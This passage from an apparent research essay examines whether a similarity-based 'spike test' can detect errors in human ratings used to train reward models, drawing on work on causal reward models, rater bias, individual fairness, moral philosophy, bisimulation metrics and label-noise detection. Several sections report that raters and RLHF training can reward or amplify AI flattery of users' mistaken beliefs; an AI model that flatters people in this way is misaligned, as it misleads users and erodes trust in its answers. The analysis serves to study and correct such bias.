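By the same reasoning, the planted phrase should have ended up there too, because when only one answer in a training pair had the phrase, that answer was preferred about 94% of the time. CausalRM mostly ignored the phrase, which is encouraging, but the objective doesn't explain why. Yang and colleagues prove that a method like theirs can recover the causal features under certain conditions. One is that the reward doesn't depend on the spurious features once the causal ones are known. If flattery affects the ratings and the ratings are taken as the reward, this condition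 makes flattery causal by definition. The proof also requires data from several environments in which the spurious features vary, and a representation that stays the same across them, but the training objective doesn't compare environments.

Crome has a different weakness because it still trains on the original preferences, including any that reward flattery. The tied pairs train it to score flattering and blunt answers equally when both answer the wrong question, but they don't correct its scores for flattering answers to the right question. Gemini might have left flattery off the list of attributes to rule it out, but then none of the rewritten pairs would isolate it. Gemini is also told which answer people accepted when it lists what raises or lowers an attribute. If people accepted the flattering one, Gemini could easily list praise as something that makes an answer more helpful.

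### How much raters reward flattery

The evidence that raters reward flattery is mixed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much answers in three preference datasets validated what the user had said. In HH-RLHF, the dialogue dataset CausalRM was trained on, the preferred answer was more validating than the other in 35.5% of pairs and less validating in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries.

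People are often right, and an answer should then agree with them, so much of this isn't flattery. The cases where the user is wrong are more worrying. For mistaken claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly preferred the less validating answers. A designer therefore can't tell whether raters reward flattery without looking at the particular dataset.

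Even a small bias can matter because training may amplify it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically when this happens. With light training, it happens roughly when answers that agree with users' false beliefs get a higher average reward than answers that correct them.

Collecting more ratings may not help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias, and checking whether they agree won't remove it.

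### Separating the causes of ratings from the causes of value

Someone who favours causal distances can reply that the diagram leaves out value itself, and that experiments and outside knowledge can add it. This is a good reply, but each way of adding it requires something that the ratings don't contain.

A researcher could measure how much flattery affects ratings by adding praise to some answers, removing it from others, keeping the advice the same and collecting new ratings. But a similar experiment that varied the quality of the advice would show that quality affects ratings too, so the researcher would also need a measure of value that flattery can't influence. In maths, the answer key provides one. For a review of a business plan, the measure might be how the business does, which takes years to find out and depends on many other things.

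Another option is to change what the raters know. The white lines in the robot scene gave people a better view without moving the hand or the object. If a rating changes when the rater is better informed, the original rating probably reflected a mistake. For flattery, raters could check an answer's claims before scoring it, or see a version without the praise. The researcher has to guess what the raters are missing, as OpenAI did with depth, and has to be right that the new conditions are better.

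The reward model also needs access to the missing variable. If an embedding of the robot's camera image contains no information about depth, splitting it into two parts won't add any. Likewise, the text of an answer doesn't determine whether its claims are true.

Outside knowledge can also rule out flattery directly. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for answers that agree with the user by just enough to stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. A program that does this must recognise when an answer agrees with the user and when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues obtain this information by labelling each of the user's claims as valid, invalid, contested and so on. Their automatic grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples. This is accurate enough to be useful, but contested claims have no agreed answer for the grader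 to match.

Crome gets its outside knowledge from a language model, which may have the same bias as the raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, using grades from a language model, and varied the grader's scoring instructions. When the instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony, the trained model wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than when they downplayed them. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values that were likely to produce it. Values picked at random had effects in both directions.

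Sometimes no fact about the world will settle whether flattery belongs among the causal variables. Someone who shares a first poem may want encouragement more than criticism, and a warm answer may really be better for them than a frank one. An experiment can measure how warmth affects the rating and the person's later writing, but someone still has to decide whether warmth is part of what makes the answer good.

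## The view that similarity already presupposes values

A designer who measures distance in causal variables must first decide whether warmth is part of what makes an answer good, and that is a question about values. Some philosophers would say that measuring any distance between situations requires a decision of this kind. On their view, similarity can't serve as an independent check on people's moral judgements, because judging two situations to be alike already depends on a moral judgement about which differences matter.

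### Treating similar people similarly

The argument is easiest to follow for individual fairness, the idea that inspired the smoothness condition of Mancuso and colleagues. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, wanted to prevent discrimination by companies that sort people into categories, such as a credit card company that uses data on people's browsing and shopping to decide which cards to show them. Their classifier *M* gives each person *x* a set of probabilities *M*(*x*), such as a 70% chance of seeing the best offer. Fairness requires that, for every two people,

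*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

Here *d* measures how much two people differ for the task at hand, and *D* measures how differently the classifier treats them. If there are only two outcomes, *D* can be the difference between the two people's chances of getting the good one. The condition is the same as in the spike test, with treatment in place of reward.

*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) gives the example of two college applicants from the same school with similar grades and test scores, whom a similarity metric places 0.01 apart. A classifier trained on past admissions scores one at 0.9 and the other, whose family is poorer, at 0.7. The gap of 0.2 is far more than the metric allows, so the classifier counts as unfair. But the applicants are 0.01 apart only because whoever built the metric left out family wealth. If the metric included wealth and placed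 them 0.3 apart, the same scores would count as fair.

Dwork and colleagues are open about this. They want the metric to capture the truth about who is similar for the task or, failing that, the best approximation society can agree on. They expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply it and the public to debate it. They call justifying the assumption that such a metric is available "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework. The framework works the same way whether or not the metric is correct. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, thinks the difficulty of obtaining a metric has held back the idea's practical use.

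The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart raised this problem in the chapter "Justice and Morality" of *The Concept of Law* (1961), where he discussed the precept "treat like cases alike". Any group of people will resemble each other in some ways and differ in others, so Hart calls the precept "an empty form" until someone has established which resemblances and differences are relevant. It is just to treat red-haired murderers like other murderers and unjust to treat the insane like the sane, but the precept alone can't establish that sanity is relevant and hair colour isn't. Goodman later made much the same complaint about similarity in general. Hart adds that people with different moral outlooks may never agree on what is relevant.

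Hart does describe one setting where the question has an answer. When an official applies an existing law, the law specifies which differences count. Anyone can then ask whether the official applied it evenly, and Hart accepts that an official can justly administer an unjust law. The spike test could work the same way. If raters follow a written guide under which accuracy matters and length doesn't, a designer can base the distance on the guide. The test would then find ratings that depart from the guide, but not mistakes in the guide itself.

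### Fleisher's objections

Fleisher argues that individual fairness can't be the definition of fairness, though it may still be one useful tool among several.

A system can treat similar people similarly and be unfair to all of them. In one of Fleisher's cases, a system advises a college to reject every applicant. In another, designers make a system that scores people's risk of reoffending satisfy individual fairness, then raise everyone's score by the same large amount for no reason. Neither system treats two people more differently than the metric allows. A defender of individual fairness might call these systems unjust rather than unfair, but Fleisher replies that a rejected applicant who complained of unfairness would be using the word correctly.

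The spike test also can't detect an error that adds three points to every rating, because the gaps between ratings stay the same. The test can still be used, because it requires only that violations usually indicate errors, not that every error causes a violation. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) argue that fairness should be defined by comparisons, and that any failure of individual fairness should leave finite evidence. On this view, rejecting every applicant would presumably be some other kind of wrong, because no comparison between two applicants would reveal it.

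Fleisher also warns against learning the metric from human judges, often called arbiters. Averaging many judges' ratings removes random errors but not a prejudice they share. Statistical comparisons between social groups might reveal such a prejudice even when no comparison between two individuals does, so Fleisher recommends using both methods.

The objection closest to Hart's is about two universities that both want to admit students who will succeed. At one, a system has learned from past decisions to prefer white applicants. Its predictions are accurate, because racism at the university and among employers holds Black students back. The other university adds points to Black applicants' test scores, to allow for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Under its metric, a white applicant who scored 1400 is similar to a Black applicant who scored 1250.

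A designer can construct a metric under which either system satisfies individual fairness, and both metrics take race into account. Fleisher considers the first system clearly worse, even for someone who has doubts about affirmative action. Distinguishing the two requires a moral judgement about when race may count, and neither the concept of similarity nor the purpose of the task supplies it. Hart thought that purpose could sometimes settle the matter, as when a law to relieve poverty obviously calls for attention to need. But both systems have the same purpose, to admit students who will succeed, and race helps to predict success at the first university precisely because of the injustice there.

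Removing race from the data wouldn't avoid the judgement. A system can infer race from correlated features, and a metric that ignored race would rule out the second university's policy along with the first's.

A defender can accept all this and still say that a metric is a good way to collect moral judgements and apply them consistently. Fleisher finds this reply promising, although it means giving up the claim that the metric explains what fairness is. That concession matters little for the spike test, which was never meant to define value. A designer who has made the value judgement that length is irrelevant can then use it to find thousands of ratings that depend on length, in answers nobody had yet applied it to.

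### Values that don't fit on one scale

Fleisher's remaining objection is that many tasks have no correct metric. An admissions committee has to choose between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and both scored 1300 on the SAT, an entrance test. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The committee can't decide. Then Claire retakes the test and scores 1320, and the committee still can't decide, which seems reasonable.

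If the two had been equally good at first, any improvement would have put Claire ahead. So they weren't equal, even though neither was better. Philosophers call this *insensitivity to sweetening*. They call values *incommensurable* when no common measure applies to them, which may be true here of service to the community and intellectual achievement.

Fleisher argues that no metric can represent this case. Let Alice be the ideal applicant, and let Claire⁺ be Claire with the higher score.

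1. The committee can't choose between Bridget and Claire, so *d*(Alice, Bridget) = *d*(Alice, Claire).
2. It can't choose between Bridget and Claire⁺ either, so *d*(Alice, Bridget) = *d*(Alice, Claire⁺).
3. The higher score brings Claire closer to the ideal, so *d*(Alice, Claire⁺) < *d*(Alice, Claire).

The first two lines make Claire and Claire⁺ equally far from Alice, and the third line contradicts this.

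However, inferring that the distances are equal because the committee can't choose treats indecision as a tie, and the example was supposed to show that indecision isn't always a tie. A metric could place Bridget 3 units from Alice, Claire 3.2 and Claire⁺ 3.1 without implying that Bridget is the best of the three, because applicants can fall short of an ideal in different ways. The argument does rule out a metric that would let us determine all of the committee's preferences.

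Incommensurability is a bigger problem for the other side of the smoothness condition, the gap in value. The spike test requires a single number for the value of each situation. If Claire⁺ gets a higher number than Claire, Bridget's number can't equal both, so the rater has to make up a ranking between Bridget and at least one of them where the committee has none.

In a workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values*, the philosopher Chang (2025) suggests a way round this. Chang thinks that options like Bridget and Claire are *on a par*. They are comparable and in the same range overall, but they are very different in kind, and neither is better than the other or exactly as good. Other philosophers say that such options can't be compared, or that it is vague which is better. Chang reports that the philosopher Kit Fine is developing a mathematics that represents approximate differences in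 value between options, rather than a value for each option.

As a rough, made-up example, suppose Claire⁺ is better than Claire by exactly 0.1, and Claire's advantage over Bridget lies somewhere between −1.5 and 1.5. The advantage of Claire⁺ over Bridget then lies between −1.4 and 1.6. Both ranges include zero, so neither settles the choice against Bridget, even though Claire⁺ is better than Claire. A spike test could use such ranges by flagging a pair only if the smallest gap in the range is more than the distance allows. It would flag fewer pairs, and raters would have to give ranges instead of single scores.

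### What cruel acts have in common

The objections so far leave open whether someone could describe the relevant features in neutral terms once the moral judgements had been made. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) gives reasons to doubt it. McDowell describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what a situation requires, and he thinks nobody could turn this sensitivity into a set of rules. However subtle the rules, there would be cases where applying them mechanically seemed wrong to the person who wrote them, even though that person hadn't changed their mind.

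McDowell went further in a 1981 paper, *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*. He argued that if someone listed everything an evaluative word applies to, using only non-evaluative descriptions, there might be no way to see from those descriptions why exactly these things belong together. One may have to understand the evaluative word first. This idea is now called *shapelessness*, a label from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes examples from Margaret Little. It can be cruel to kick a dog, tease someone who is easily hurt or forget to send a friend a party invitation, but a doctor who causes pain during a spinal tap is not being cruel. Little thinks that nobody can say what the cruel acts share without using the concept of cruelty.

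If shapelessness is true, no distance built from neutral descriptions will put all the cruel acts in one region and everything else outside it. So no such distance can be perfectly aligned in the sense that Tramèr and colleagues defined.

Smoothness requires much less than that. On a map of descriptions, cruel acts could form hundreds of separate patches, with kicked dogs in one and missing invitations in another, while values still changed gradually within and around each patch. Kicking a dog is close to kicking it slightly less hard, and the two are about equally cruel. Smoothness would fail only if close neighbours on the map often had very different values, which doesn't follow from shapelessness. But shapelessness does mean that finding one patch gives a learner little help in finding the next. Someone who knew about the dog and the teasing only from neutral descriptions would have no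 reason to expect the invitation to belong with them. Shapelessness is therefore more of a problem for predicting the value of unfamiliar situations than for checking ratings of familiar ones.

It is also far from established. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature, and notes that McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against it. Väyrynen also argues that it isn't peculiar to values. It may be just as hard to say what painful things have in common without using the concept of pain, and philosophers have notoriously struggled to define even "horse" or "red" in other terms.

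A neural network can learn to recognise horses without a definition if people have labelled enough pictures. A network could presumably learn a distance suited to cruelty in a similar way, from people's judgements about what is cruel or from text in which they call things cruel. So even if shapelessness is true, it rules out only a value-free distance, and a designer could still have a useful distance that depends on values.

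### Features that count both ways

Jonathan Dancy and other philosophers have connected shapelessness with *holism about reasons*. As Väyrynen states this view, a feature that is a reason for an act in one context may be no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. Roberts (2011) argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that shapelessness requires both a radical form of holism and *moral particularism*, roughly the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles. Väyrynen disagrees, because several separate principles, each with exceptions, could hold for a value even if the cases they cover had no descriptive feature in common.

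Väyrynen quotes an example from Simon Kirchin in which a child badly wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it might be cruel, but it can be kind if the child's teeth are at risk. If someone has just hurt the child's feelings, sharing may be kinder after all.

This sounds fatal to smoothness, but it isn't. Let *g* be 1 if the adult shares the chocolate and 0 if not, and let *t* run from 0 for no risk to the teeth to 1 for a serious risk. Suppose the value of the act is

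*R* = 2*g*(1 − 2*t*).

Sharing adds 2 when there is no risk, makes no difference when *t* is 0.5, and subtracts 2 when the risk is serious. The values are nevertheless smooth over the distance

*d* = 2|*g* − *g*′| + 4|*t* − *t*′|,

where *g*′ and *t*′ describe a second situation. Changing *g* never changes the value by more than 2, and moving *t* from 0 to 1 never changes it by more than 4. The distance limits the size of a feature's effect and says nothing about its direction, so a feature can count in favour in one case and against in another. Holism does rule out a simple scoring system in which sharing chocolate always earns the same number of points.

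Still, the test becomes less sensitive. Each weight has to allow for the feature's largest effect in any context, so it will be too large where the effect is smaller. When *t* is 0.5, sharing makes no difference, but the distance allows a gap of 2, so the test would miss an error of 1.5 points. McDowell describes an extreme case. He argues that when a situation calls for courage, a truly brave person doesn't weigh the danger against the reasons to stay. The danger is *silenced*, meaning it is no reason to leave at all. A weight large enough for ordinary decisions about danger would be far too large here.

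Kirchin's example raises a harder problem, because he thinks there may be no end to the features that can change the verdict. The distance needs a term for each feature, so the designer might never be able to finish it. Suppose the designer includes the risk to the teeth but leaves out hurt feelings. Two situations that differ only in whether someone has hurt the child's feelings will then be at distance zero, and the test will flag a rater who sensibly treats them differently.

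### Working with distances that contain values

One reply is that values depend on other facts. Most philosophers accept *supervenience*, the principle that two situations can't differ in value unless they also differ in some non-evaluative respect.

Supervenience supports one check that requires almost no moral judgement. If a rater gives the same answer, in the same circumstances, a 3 and later an 8, at least one of those ratings is wrong. But supervenience doesn't limit how much value may change when situations differ slightly. If ratings run from 0 to 10, a designer could set the distance between any two different situations at 10. So a value-free distance exists, but this one is nearly useless because every possible set of values would be smooth over it, and the test would flag only conflicting ratings of the same situation.

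A more practical reply is to stop using a single distance for everything. Chang proposes separate small AI models for sets of choices in which the same values matter. Hiring for a factory, a hospital and a university department would require different models, because each needs a different sort of person. Chang thinks that people who know the field, together with experts on values, could draw most of the boundaries intuitively. The proposal is about AI that makes decisions, not about distances, but a designer could apply it to the spike test by giving each set its own distance and comparing ratings only within a set, which would hold the context fixed. But the test could then no longer detect a rating that makes sense within its own set but conflicts with ratings in another.

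Chang's proposal still builds values into the distance, because sorting choices by what matters in them is a value judgement. Chang wouldn't see this as a fault, since she objects to AI that relies on neutral stand-ins for values. One example is a recruitment program at Amazon that looked for applicants who resembled past successful employees. Most of those employees were men, and the program marked down applications that mentioned, for example, being captain of a women's chess club. Chang wants models to work instead with evaluative facts, such as how productive or loyal a candidate is, and to hand the choice back to people when the options are on a par. If a hiring committee then commits itself to productivity, the model gives productivity more weight from then on. A distance built on those weights would change too, so ratings from before and after the commitment could conflict without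 either set being mistaken. The draft reports no experiments, and Chang expects such a system to be very difficult to build.

A designer could also leave some distances undefined. Fleisher considers replacing the metric with a partial ranking of who is more similar to whom, but notes that this would lose the size of the differences, which the spike test needs. It might be better to keep numbers for the pairs that people feel able to judge and set no direct limit on the rest. Dwork and colleagues note that their framework doesn't strictly require the triangle inequality, so the missing distances wouldn't make it unusable.

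The reply that best fits how people reason about ethics is *reflective equilibrium*, a method in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two agree. Fleisher discusses it as a defence of individual fairness, and accepts that it might justify belief in a metric without making the metric a definition of fairness. For the spike test, the designer would start with a provisional distance and show people the pairs of ratings that violate it. For example, the distance might treat two actions from Wynn and colleagues as similar: no longer bringing wine to a recovering alcoholic's game nights, and no longer colouring with a son who lost his crayons. The test would flag the gap between their ratings, and someone reading the pair would see that protecting a person from harm is a good reason for it. The designer would then add that feature to the distance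 and keep both ratings. For another pair, the reader might find no good reason for the gap and correct a rating instead.

All of this can be done with a distance that depends on values, but it requires people to hold some judgements more firmly than others and to be willing to correct a rating when they can't justify the difference. Otherwise, a designer could make any set of ratings pass by changing only the distance.

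## Can a distance learned from feedback expose errors in that feedback?

Ratings are the most direct evidence of which differences matter to people, so a program might learn its distance from them. But if some ratings are wrong, the program may learn to treat the mistakes as real differences between situations. The faulty ratings then look smooth, and the spike test finds nothing. A designer who keeps changing the distance until every rating passes at least has a chance to notice the problem, but a program may make the same changes unseen.

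### Why the test can come back empty

In the extreme case, the distance is simply the gap in observed reward. If *R̂*(*x*) is the observed reward of situation *x*, then

*d*(*x*, *y*) = |*R̂*(*x*) − *R̂*(*y*)|.

This distance is symmetric, gives zero for a situation and itself, and obeys the triangle inequality. (It also gives zero for two different situations with the same reward, which makes no difference to the test.) Because the distance between two situations equals the gap in their rewards, no pair violates the smoothness condition, and the detection algorithm would stop without marking anything even if every rating were random.

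Nobody would choose this distance on purpose. But any distance that is at least as large for every pair has the same effect, and reinforcement learning has a well-known one. The *bisimulation metric* counts two states as close when they give similar rewards and lead to similar futures. For an agent with a fixed policy, it is

*d*(*x*, *y*) = |*r*ₓ − *r*ᵧ| + *γW*(*P*ₓ, *P*ᵧ).

Here *r*ₓ is the average reward the agent gets in state *x*, *P*ₓ gives the probabilities of the next state, and *γ* is a number below 1 that discounts the future. *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn *P*ₓ into *P*ᵧ. The distances between next states are also bisimulation distances, so the definition refers to itself.

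*Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021) gives the example of a robot pouring coffee, which should act the same way whatever the colour of the walls. Under a bisimulation metric, two kitchens that differ only in wall colour are at distance zero. More generally, the total discounted reward the agent can expect from two states never differs by more than the distance between them, so the agent loses little by treating close states alike.

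However, the term for the future is never negative, so the distance is always at least as large as the reward gap. If the formula uses the observed rewards, the observed reward is smooth by construction and the test finds no corrupt states.

Some versions of the distance multiply the reward gap by 1 − *c* and the future term by *c*. The observed reward is then smooth only after the designer multiplies all distances by 1/(1 − *c*). Leaving out this factor doesn't fix the test, because two states with different rewards and identical futures would always violate the smoothness condition, even if their rewards were correct.

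### The corner of the grid again

The "Corners" grid from *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* gives a numerical example of the effect. The top right corner has an observed reward of 11 and a true reward of 6. Suppose *γ* is 0.5 and the agent always moves left to the edge, then up to the goal in the top left corner, where it stays and keeps collecting a reward of 10.

From the corrupt corner, the agent observes rewards of 11, 7, 8, 9, 10, 10 and so on. From the cell to its left, it observes 7, 8, 9, 10, 10 and so on. Since each cell leads to one definite next cell, the bisimulation distance is the sum of the gaps at each step, with each step counting half as much as the one before:

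4 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ = 4.875.

The table gives the results for the corner and its two neighbours, along with the distances the same formula would produce from the true rewards.

| Pair of cells | Gap in observed reward | Steps between cells | Bisimulation distance, observed rewards | Bisimulation distance, true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner (11) and neighbour (7) | 4 | 1 | 4.88 | 1.88 |
| Corner (11) and neighbour (6) | 5 | 1 | 5.06 | 0.06 |
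| Neighbour (7) and neighbour (6) | 1 | 2 | 1.94 | 1.94 |

The corner's false reward can be detected when distance is measured in steps, but not when it is the bisimulation distance computed from the observed rewards. The corner and the cell below it are actually almost equivalent, only 0.06 apart, but the false reward puts them 5 units apart in the computed distance.

The last column shows that, with true rewards, the formula exposes the corner about as clearly as counting steps does, so the formula itself isn't the problem. But a designer who had the true rewards wouldn't need the test.

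### Learning bisimulation distances in practice

In practice, a neural network learns to place states so that the distances between them approximate the bisimulation metric. Researchers have mostly studied rewards that carry too little information, rather than false rewards. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong proved that the largest distance between any two states is at most a fixed multiple of the largest reward gap. So if an agent has received only zero rewards so far, the distance between any two states is zero, and the network may learn to represent all states as a single point, which is called *collapse*. A spike test that used the distance at this stage would treat the first real reward as an error.

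They also found that learned distances can grow out of control when the network predicts future states badly. They limited the size of the representations, gave the agent an extra reward for reaching states it couldn't yet predict, and trained the network to work out which action led from one state to the next. In one test, an agent had to balance a pole and earned rewards only within 1% of the usual range of angles. An earlier bisimulation method struggled. A standard algorithm without bisimulation succeeded, but failed once the researchers added enough irrelevant numbers to its input. The improved method coped with both the rare rewards and the irrelevant numbers.

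The theory accounts for reward errors only as a term in a bound on the error in the agent's value estimates. With *γ* = 0.5 and equal weights on the present gap and the future, one unit of reward error can add 8 units to the error in value. The corner's error of 5 could add as much as 40, although no state in the grid is worth more than 20 in discounted true reward. The bound also can't be used to locate the error.

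Later repairs have the same limitation. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that comparing average rewards can hide real differences. Suppose an agent chooses at random between two actions. In one state the first action earns 1 and the second earns 0, and in another state these rewards are swapped. The average rewards are equal, so the usual reward gap is zero. Zhang and colleagues instead average the gap over all pairs of actions, which gives 0.5. They also let the balance between present rewards and future states change during training. Agents learned better in simulated control tasks with these changes, but the new reward gap is never smaller than the old one, so false rewards are at least as hard to detect.

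Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, replace the observed reward with a prediction that always includes some random variation, so the metric separates states even when all the rewards are zero. The prediction comes from a network trained on the observed rewards, so a false reward that the network learns will still increase the distance between states. If the network doesn't learn the false reward, the error may be detectable.

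### What a rich enough description permits

Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, studied how little a similarity condition may demand. Suppose that any two people with different records are at distance 1, and that the treatments they receive can't differ by more than 1. If the records identify each person uniquely, as fingerprints or DNA would, every way of treating people satisfies individual fairness.

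The condition protects fewer applicants as their records become more detailed. If records contain only a grade and a test score, many applicants will have identical records, and the condition requires equal treatment for them. Each added feature separates some of these applicants, and the condition no longer requires that they be treated equally. Räz's proof uses a very crude distance, but the same problem arises with any distance that gives enough weight to features that single people out. A learner with hundreds of features for each answer can probably find some combination that separates a wrongly rated answer from its neighbours.

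Räz also considers a distance based only on labels, in which two job applicants count as identical if they are equally likely to be suitable for the job. Räz assumes these labels are correct. If they were biased ratings instead, two equally suitable applicants with different ratings would count as different, and the condition would allow a system to treat them differently.

Another of Räz's constructions shows that some errors can go undetected even with a perfect distance. A *folding map* reverses the order of scores within a range and shifts everything above it down to match. Suppose raters reverse the order of answers worth between 5 and 6, and take 2 points off answers worth more than 6. An answer worth 5.2 gets 4.8, one worth 5.8 gets 4.2, and one worth 7 gets 5. Some worse answers now score higher than better ones, but no two scores are further apart than before, so if the true scores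 were smooth, the folded ones are too. Räz worries that someone could use a fold to harm a group whose scores cluster in the reversed range.

### Isolated mistakes and shared bias

A learned distance can expose errors in the feedback it was learned from, because learners rarely fit every rating exactly. An error remains as a spike when the learner can't predict it from the features it has.

Suppose ten frank reviews of business plans and ten flattering ones all deserve a 3. In one dataset, a rater mistakenly gives one frank review an 8. In another, the raters give all ten flattering reviews an 8. The learner's only input is whether a review is flattering, and it measures the distance between two reviews as the gap between the scores it predicts for them.

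With the single slip, the learner predicts 3.5 for every frank review and 3 for every flattering one. The distance between any two reviews is at most 0.5, so the rating of 8 clashes with the other nineteen. With the shared bias, the learner predicts 3 for frank reviews and 8 for flattering ones. The learned distance now includes the bias, putting the two kinds 5 apart, exactly the gap in their ratings, so nothing clashes. If the learner could also use the exact wording of each review, it could memorise the single slip and hide that too.

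Work on preference data is consistent with the view that a distance learned from feedback can expose errors in that feedback. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) describes a method that learns a measure of similarity from people's preferences, then rewards a robot for behaving like the examples they preferred. The method's performance stayed stable when up to 20% of the labels were wrong, while the performance of rival methods fell by as much as 73% on some datasets. When 40% of the labels were wrong, every method did worse.

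But random errors in feedback can also make a reward model a worse source of distances, even if it still ranks answers fairly accurately. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of training pairs. The models' accuracy at ranking answers was fairly insensitive to this. The gap between the scores of the two answers shrank sooner, and halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for one model and 33% for another. The correlation between reward and answer length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped, so a distance taken from such a model would increasingly measure length.

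### Evidence from mislabelled images

The best quantitative evidence comes from research on mislabelled pictures. In *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict*, Zhu, Dong and Liu (2021) compared each picture's label with those of its ten nearest neighbours and marked it as wrong if it differed from the most common label among them. This resembles the spike test, but with categories instead of rewards.

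They ran this vote using distances from a network that had learned from the pictures alone, and again using distances from the output of a network trained on the faulty labels. The table gives F₁ scores, which combine the share of marked labels that are wrong with the share of wrong labels that the method marks. A perfect score is 100. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are standard collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 categories.

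| Type of error | CIFAR-10, learned without labels | CIFAR-10, learned from faulty labels | CIFAR-100, learned without labels | CIFAR-100, learned from faulty labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real human errors (about 16% and 40% of labels) | 82.3 | 56.2 | 73.2 | 57.4 |
| Random category, 60% of labels | 93.2 | 82.4 | 84.5 | 70.7 |
| Always the next category, 30% of labels | 82.5 | 75.2 | 65.4 | 56.8 |
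| Dependent on the picture, 40% of labels | 81.1 | 63.1 | 74.3 | 63.9 |

The distance learned without labels did better in every case, and its lead was largest for real human errors. We would expect this if people's mistakes follow patterns that a network can learn. The rest of the table fits that explanation less well, because the lead was smallest when the errors replaced each category with the next, which is also a pattern.

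A second experiment used the same fixed network for both methods and trained only one final layer on the faulty labels. The lead on human errors fell to 4.5 points on CIFAR-10 (87.4 against 83.0) and 3.9 on CIFAR-100. So a distance only partly learned from faulty feedback can still expose many of the faults. A network trained on the *correct* CIFAR-10 labels scored 98.4, which is consistent with the grid result, where the distance based on true rewards exposed the corner.

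Hardly anyone disputes the correct label for a picture of a cat or a lorry, but people often disagree about the correct rating for a piece of advice. The experiments are therefore good evidence about absorption, but they don't show how well the test would work on human values.

### Leaving the ratings out

The obvious remedy is to learn the distance from data without ratings, as Zhu and colleagues did. In reinforcement learning, the network could learn from just how states follow one another. For written answers, it could learn from ordinary text.

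This stops the ratings from shaping the distance, but it doesn't help when neighbours share an error. If 60% of CIFAR-10 labels are wrong at random, typically 40% of a picture's neighbours still have the right label and about 7% have each of the nine wrong ones, so the right label easily wins the vote. But if 60% of the neighbours share the same wrong label, that label wins, and the method marks the correct labels as errors.

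Sieberichs, Geerkens and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in *Analyzing Training-Free Corruption Detection for Object Detection Datasets*, when they applied the method to photographs in which people had drawn a box around each object and labelled it. With 40% of the labels replaced at random, F₁ scores were about 95. When each wrong label was instead the next category in a list, scores levelled off near 60. Nearly half of the objects were people, and the rule relabelled so many of them as potted plants that the false potted plants far outnumbered the real ones. The method also misjudged how many labels in each category were wrong, so identical neighbours weren't the only cause.

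Errors are also hard to find when they are rare. In a version of the data that others had already cleaned, the most cautious of five networks marked 1,794 boxes, only 39 of which had real errors. Most of the rest showed objects partly hidden or cut off. Deleting every marked box would mainly remove unusual but correct examples.

The ratings can also influence the test through the choice of scale. A distance learned from text doesn't determine how many points two values may differ by per unit of distance. If the designer picks the smallest scale at which all the ratings pass, the test finds no errors, just as multiplying the grid distances by five hid the corrupt corner. Even a rule that lets 95% of pairs pass assumes something about how common errors are.

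Even unrated text reflects its writers' values. If the writers whose work trained the network routinely treat praise as part of good advice, the network may place flattering answers near helpful ones, and raters with the same habit will then look consistent.

### Trusted cases

Designers could instead learn the distance from a small set of carefully checked ratings, then use that distance to test the other ratings. This is a practical version of the last column in the grid table. The trusted ratings must stay separate, because a learner that also trains on the doubtful ones can absorb their errors as before.

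*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* suggests that a supervisor with little time could check the suspect states where an answer would narrow the possible loss most. If the neighbours' rewards imply that one suspect state's reward is between 2 and 9 and the corner's is between 6 and 7, checking the first is usually more useful. But these ranges depend on the distance, so with a bad distance the supervisor would also check the wrong states.

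Some methods select the trusted cases automatically. Nguyen (2026), in *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*, describes a system called Relabeler, which first compares each case's label with its neighbours' labels and collects those that are probably clean. A model trained on these then checks the suspicious labels, and those that pass join the clean set for the next round. This takes much less work than checking by hand, but a group of neighbours with the same wrong label could enter the clean set at the start. The model would then learn the error and accept more labels like it.

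Hand-checked cases avoid that loop, but they can't expose an error that the trusted judges also make, such as favoring flattering answers. They can also cover too little. A trusted set with no flattering answers can't teach the learner that flattery is irrelevant.

### Comparing several distances

Different networks make different mistakes, so a designer could run the test with several distances. Sieberichs and colleagues did this with KITTI, a collection of street scenes with real errors. Five networks together found 1,195 wrong labels, while the best single network found 655. But most of the wrong labels came from a category for ambiguous or unlabelled regions, where the right label is debatable. All five networks were poor at finding badly placed boxes. In tests with planted errors, the network that was worst at finding wrong labels did well at finding misplaced boxes, and one of the networks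 best suited to finding wrong labels was the worst at finding misplaced boxes.

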